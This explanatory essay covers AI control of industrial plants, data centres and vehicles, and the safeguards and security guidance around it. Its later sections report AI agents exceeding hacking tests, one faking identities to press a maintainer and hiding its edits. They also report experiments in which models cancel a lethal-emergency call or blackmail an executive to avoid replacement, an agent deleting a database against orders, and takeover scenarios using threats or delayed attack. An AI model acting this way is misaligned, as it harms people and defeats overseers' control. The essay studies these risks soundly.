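In 2016, Google began using an AI that advised its data-centre operators on saving energy. The operators found the advice too much work to carry out and asked whether the AI could do it itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible changes and sends the best ones to the data centre.

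The local control system checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, control gradually returns to conventional rules. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, but Gamble and Gao still report an average of around 30 per cent.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doubts that anyone has publicly confirmed that Google's system uses reinforcement learning. Either way, a program was adjusting the cooling without a person approving each change.

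*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail a related system that DeepMind and Google tested on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building. The system was rewarded only for low energy use. A program with only that goal could score best by turning the cooling off, so the researchers had to add limits, such as a maximum water temperature.

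Every five minutes, the system considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicted the effect of each one, and the system kept a combination only if it met this condition for every limit $u$ on a future reading:

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the safety margin. Suppose the water must stay below 10 °C and $\alpha$ is 2. If the networks predict 9.2 °C with a spread of 0.3, the total is 9.8 and the system may use those settings. With a spread of 0.5 the total is 10.2, so it rejects them. (These numbers are invented.)

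The method rejects settings when the networks' predictions disagree, but this doesn't help if the predictions are all wrong in the same way, for example because a sensor is faulty. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee future readings would stay within the limits. The system also sometimes chose settings with uncertain results to learn from them, which is acceptable when an office might get slightly warm but wouldn't be if a reactor might overheat. The building's own management system also checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

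The researchers alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controls, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.

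The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled that braking whenever its computer was driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. That left only the safety driver as a backup, and she was looking at her phone.

None of this required a network path or a stolen password, because Uber had given the computer control of the brakes and steering. Any AI that an owner puts in charge of equipment has the same kind of access, so the first two of the six conditions hold from the start. Preventing an accident then depends on the AI's competence and whatever independent protection the owner leaves in place. JSR kept its shutdown equipment, but Uber had switched off the Volvo's independent protection.

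### What security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise infrastructure owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, assign responsibility for it and prepare for it to fail.

Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and because its developers usually build in some randomness, it may respond differently when the same situation recurs. The predictions of older kinds of machine learning can become less accurate as a plant changes, and operators may not be able to find out why the AI chose a particular setting.

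To limit the damage, the agencies recommend sending plant data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. If the AI has to control something, the owner should decide in advance when control returns to conventional automation or to a person. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity. After an accident, the log could help investigators tell whether a command came from an operator, an intruder or the AI.

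The hardest advice to apply is to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". At JSR's plant, operators watched the AI but didn't approve each valve movement. Approving each one would have lost the plant most of the benefit, as Google's operators had already discovered. But CISA and its partners have reason for concern, because a problem under active control can grow before anybody notices it. A sensible compromise is to let the AI act alone within fixed limits and require a person's approval outside them. That works better for cooling an office, where engineers know the limits well, than for a process that can fail in unexpected ways.

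The guidance is voluntary. The agencies also say AI may not meet the strict certification standards for safety equipment, and those standards may do more than the guidance to keep AI out of safety instrumented systems.

### How far AI control has spread

By late 2026, AI was advising operators at a growing number of plants, but direct control was still rare enough that companies announced each case individually.

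| Site | What the AI does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Adjusts the cooling | In use since about 2017 |
| JSR's former chemical plant, Japan | Moves valves on a distillation column | Adopted in 2023 |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Controls acid gas removal | In operation, under evaluation in 2025 |
| Ruwais petrochemical complex, United Arab Emirates | Responds to abnormal conditions | Proof of concept in 2026 |
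| Port Arthur refinery, Texas | Warns operators of problems | Pilot |
| Evonik plants in Germany and Belgium | Recommends settings | In use, with operators making the changes |

Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators got a dashboard based on AI models. Evonik is working on sending the AI's results directly to the plant's controls, so it may move from using AI for advice to using it for control, as Google did.

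In Port Arthur, the AI predicted five possible problems an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. The preliminary results don't include the number of false warnings. Operators who receive too many false warnings may start ignoring real ones.

The project in Ruwais takes over more of the operator's job than the others. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes AI agents that make some decisions for the operator when conditions become abnormal. The plant's owner still has to assess whether to use the system more widely. Honeywell, which makes the system, says it would let less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

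The security agencies warn of the opposite effect, that people who rely heavily on AI lose the skills they need when it fails. Both effects could occur, since an AI might help a new operator on an ordinary day but leave the same operator unable to cope during a breakdown. In western Ukraine and in Braham, Minnesota, utilities restored service because people could still run the equipment by hand. If AI reduces that ability, outages could last longer, whether or not AI caused them.

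Most of these examples come from companies with something to sell, which have little reason to announce an AI that worked badly. Self-driving vehicles are the largest exception to the slow spread of direct AI control, since robotaxis already carry passengers in many cities.

### Agents that exceeded their task

The controllers in these plants can only choose among a few settings. An agent built on a language model can write programs, use websites and contact people, so it has many more ways to exceed its task. Several such agents exceeded their tasks in 2026, all during tests of their hacking skills.

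In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that they had turned one of OpenAI's internal tools into a message board, and that they made another after OpenAI deleted it.

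Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Meta then disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and the model had exploited a flaw at another company.

AISI, which runs the Cooling Tower tests, has given the most detailed account of its own case. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

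In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 appears to have exceeded its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. This rate probably overstates how often the behaviour starts independently, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access.

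According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But other agents also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't say when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Specialists disagree about how to describe these incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the phrase "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and she worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, is more concerned about the agents. They repeatedly chose methods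 that nobody had authorised, and similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell is right that the agents hadn't developed a separate aim. But AISI had asked them to hack a simulated network, not to deceive a volunteer programmer. It also hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed safety-trained models wouldn't need the instruction. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents had different causes but sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure.

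### Did any of them affect a physical process?

None of the published accounts describes an agent changing a physical process. The agents broke into software companies and other computer systems, and controlling a pump or a valve wouldn't have helped them with their tests.

But software can disrupt a plant that nobody meant to attack. In January 2003, an untargeted computer worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a contractor's connection. It disabled a safety display for almost five hours, though the reactor was already shut down and operators had a backup. A malicious software package from an AI agent could similarly end up on an engineer's laptop at a waterworks, where it might stop a computer or, less probably, interfere with a controller.

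An agent that a utility has connected to its own equipment is a more direct risk, because it doesn't have to break in. In a similar case outside industry in July 2025, a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data. If an agent at a waterworks changed a set point against instructions, the result would depend on whether a float switch or a relief valve stopped the process in time, and an overflow couldn't be reversed by restoring a backup.

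### The cancelled emergency call

The agents in these incidents had nothing to gain from hurting anybody. *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, tested what models would do if they had something to gain. It placed 16 models from several companies in fictional situations where an AI managed a company's email. In one, the AI learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal.

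The executive then became trapped in a computer room with a lethal temperature and too little oxygen. This triggered an automatic call to the emergency services, which the AI could cancel. Its instructions were to use this power for drills and false alarms, and never in a real emergency. Most of the models still cancelled the call in at least some runs, which would have left the man to die.

In a related experiment, the AI could avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal the executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In other runs, telling the models not to endanger people or reveal personal information reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

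No real person was in danger, and Anthropic called the emergency scenario extremely contrived. The researchers removed most of the harmless ways for the AI to reach its goal. They also put the threat, the motive and the opportunity close together in the text, so a model might have continued it as if it were a thriller. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 per cent) than when it wrote that it was a test (6.5 per cent). This is a reason not to dismiss the results as role-play, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

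In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised the wider research on scheming AI for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons and describing models as if they had human motives. The criticism applies at least partly here. The experiment shows that some 2025 models could produce a fatal action under pressure, but it can't show how often that pressure would arise in a real company.

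Plant owners can still learn from it. The AI only had to switch off a protection layer during an emergency that had already begun, so it didn't need to understand a chemical process or create a hazard. Owners can prevent such a shutoff by wiring the alarm so that the AI can't cancel it.

### Would a hostile AI attack the grid it runs on?

An AI with a lasting aim of its own would have a reason not to damage the power supply. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would try to keep running and to gain resources, because it couldn't reach the goal otherwise. Today's largest models run in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Most of these data centres have backup diesel generators, but those need more fuel within a few days.

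Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar argued in a 2023 *Noema* essay that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. An AI needs people to generate its power, make its chips and repair its machines, so destroying them would destroy the AI too. By the same reasoning, it would spare the grid and the water that cools many data centres.

An AI that needs electricity could still damage infrastructure it doesn't depend on. A blackout in one region needn't affect a data centre in another, and an AI doesn't need a town's sewage pumps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that prepares in secret and then strikes at people and at any automated systems that could resist it. Such an AI would choose its targets, so it could spare the equipment it needed.

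An AI might also threaten an attack without carrying it out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most useful when it is held in reserve. In 2020, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, listed threats by AI systems as a subject for study. An AI that could shut off a city's water might threaten to do so unless people left the AI running. However, it would have to reveal itself to make the threat, and its operators could then switch it off. The threat would therefore work better if the AI had copies that nobody could find.

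The most common reply is that an AI could wait until it no longer needed people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI likewise turns on people only after robots can run the economy. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, are more sceptical that AI could cause human extinction, but they also say that to do so it would need, among other things, to be able to survive without human maintainers.

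No AI has that ability today, because people still build the chips and repair the power lines. Even the people who most fear a hostile AI don't usually expect it to start by wrecking the grid. In both *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI uses biological weapons, which would leave the power stations standing.

All of these arguments are about an AI that plans for its own survival. The agents AISI tested were trying to finish an exercise, and one drew attention to itself by pestering a stranger in public. An agent like that might not realize that opening a breaker could cut off its own electricity, so its dependence on the grid would do little to stop it.
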